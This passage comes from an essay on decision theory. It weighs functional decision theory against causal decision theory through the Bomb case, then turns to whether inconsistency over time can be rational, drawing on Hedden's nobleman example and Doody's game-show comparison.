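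Even with both assumptions, the reply doesn't settle what to do. An agent that expects to take Right will see a bomb both in the simulation and in reality, so it should think it has about an even chance of being real. Taking Left is then a terrible gamble by CDT's standards. An agent that expects to take Left will hardly ever see a bomb outside the simulation, so it can take Left with little fear. Each expectation therefore supports the choice it predicts. This may reassure an agent already disposed to take Left, but it gives an agent disposed to take Right no reason to change.

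The recommendation also depends on extraordinary confidence in the predictor. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the predictor is a fraud who put the bomb in Left on the toss of a coin. The rule "take Left" then carries a risk of about one in two thousand of burning to death. FDT would recommend it only to someone who would accept that risk to save $100, which means valuing their life at less than about $200,000. FDT would therefore recommend that most people take Right in any version of Bomb they might actually face. MacAskill can still stipulate that the predictor's record is beyond doubt, and FDT's defenders then have to accept that the theory recommends taking Left and burning to death.

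### Living with inconsistency

A causal theorist can instead accept that rational agents disagree with their later selves. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, Simon Burgess and James Joyce both hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. This is plausible in Newcomb's problem, where CDT's advice changes because what the agent can influence changes, much as studying makes sense before an exam but not after it.

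Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for ways of choosing that the best theory of action endorses. The dispute is partly about that word, since both sides agree about which commitments to make in advance. But they also disagree about whether to pick up $1,000 at noon. Burgess and Joyce's position is harder to defend in the case of the buyer who pays on Monday, because that buyer's influence over the boxes is the same on both days.

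Hedden offers a more general defence, based on his view that an agent's options are only the decisions it can make now. He adapts Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman, who in this version will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty, he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At sixty, he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to make its own gift whatever the other does, but if both give, the gifts cancel out, and both selves would rather have kept the money.

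Many philosophers infer from cases like this that the agent's preferences are irrational. Hedden reconstructs their reasoning as the No Way Out Argument: whatever the nobleman does, he will either make a single choice that he ought not to make or complete a sequence that he ought not to complete. Hedden replies that "ought" applies only to decisions. The nobleman may be able to decide at twenty on a whole sequence, and that decision can be rational or irrational. But the sequence itself isn't one of his options, so it makes no sense to say that he ought or ought not to complete it. Like Schwarz, Hedden compares the two selves to prisoners who can each choose rationally and still inform on each other.

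This doesn't excuse everything that ends badly. If the young nobleman knew that he could bind his later self and signed the contract without doing so, that decision was irrational. Some preferences are also irrational. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple might pay ten cents for each of three swaps and end up with the kind of pie they started with. Hedden suggests that these circular preferences are irrational because no set of reasons could support them, not because they lead to the loss of thirty cents. He also mentions a rival view, close to Schwarz's, that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself.

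Hedden holds that needing to remove an option doesn't show a fault in an agent's theory or preferences. This view can seem too forgiving, especially if nothing has changed between the agent's choices. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why the view would seem too forgiving even if Hedden is right.

Doody compares two game shows. In the first, you slightly prefer a beach holiday to a skiing holiday, so you put a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday. A moment later you change your mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second, you prefer a ranch to a cruise, and you know there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch is in box B. You put the voucher there, learn that the ranch is in box A, and take box A. You have forgone $50 in both games, but only your choices in the first seem irrational.

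Doody attributes the difference to people's desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. In the first game, you could have taken the beach holiday and nobody would have known about your change of heart. In the second, you could not have hidden your bad luck. On this account, the apparent rule about whole sequences is an ordinary reason for making one choice rather than another, and it applies to people because they care how their behaviour looks.

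This fits someone who keeps swapping fruit better than it fits a two-boxer, who cares only about money and has no reputation to protect. Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about agents like that. But the complaint against CDT rests on CDT's own calculation as well as on how the two-boxer's behaviour looks. At eight o'clock, the agent expects its noon self's way of choosing to cost it $979,000, and it would expect the same loss if nobody were watching.
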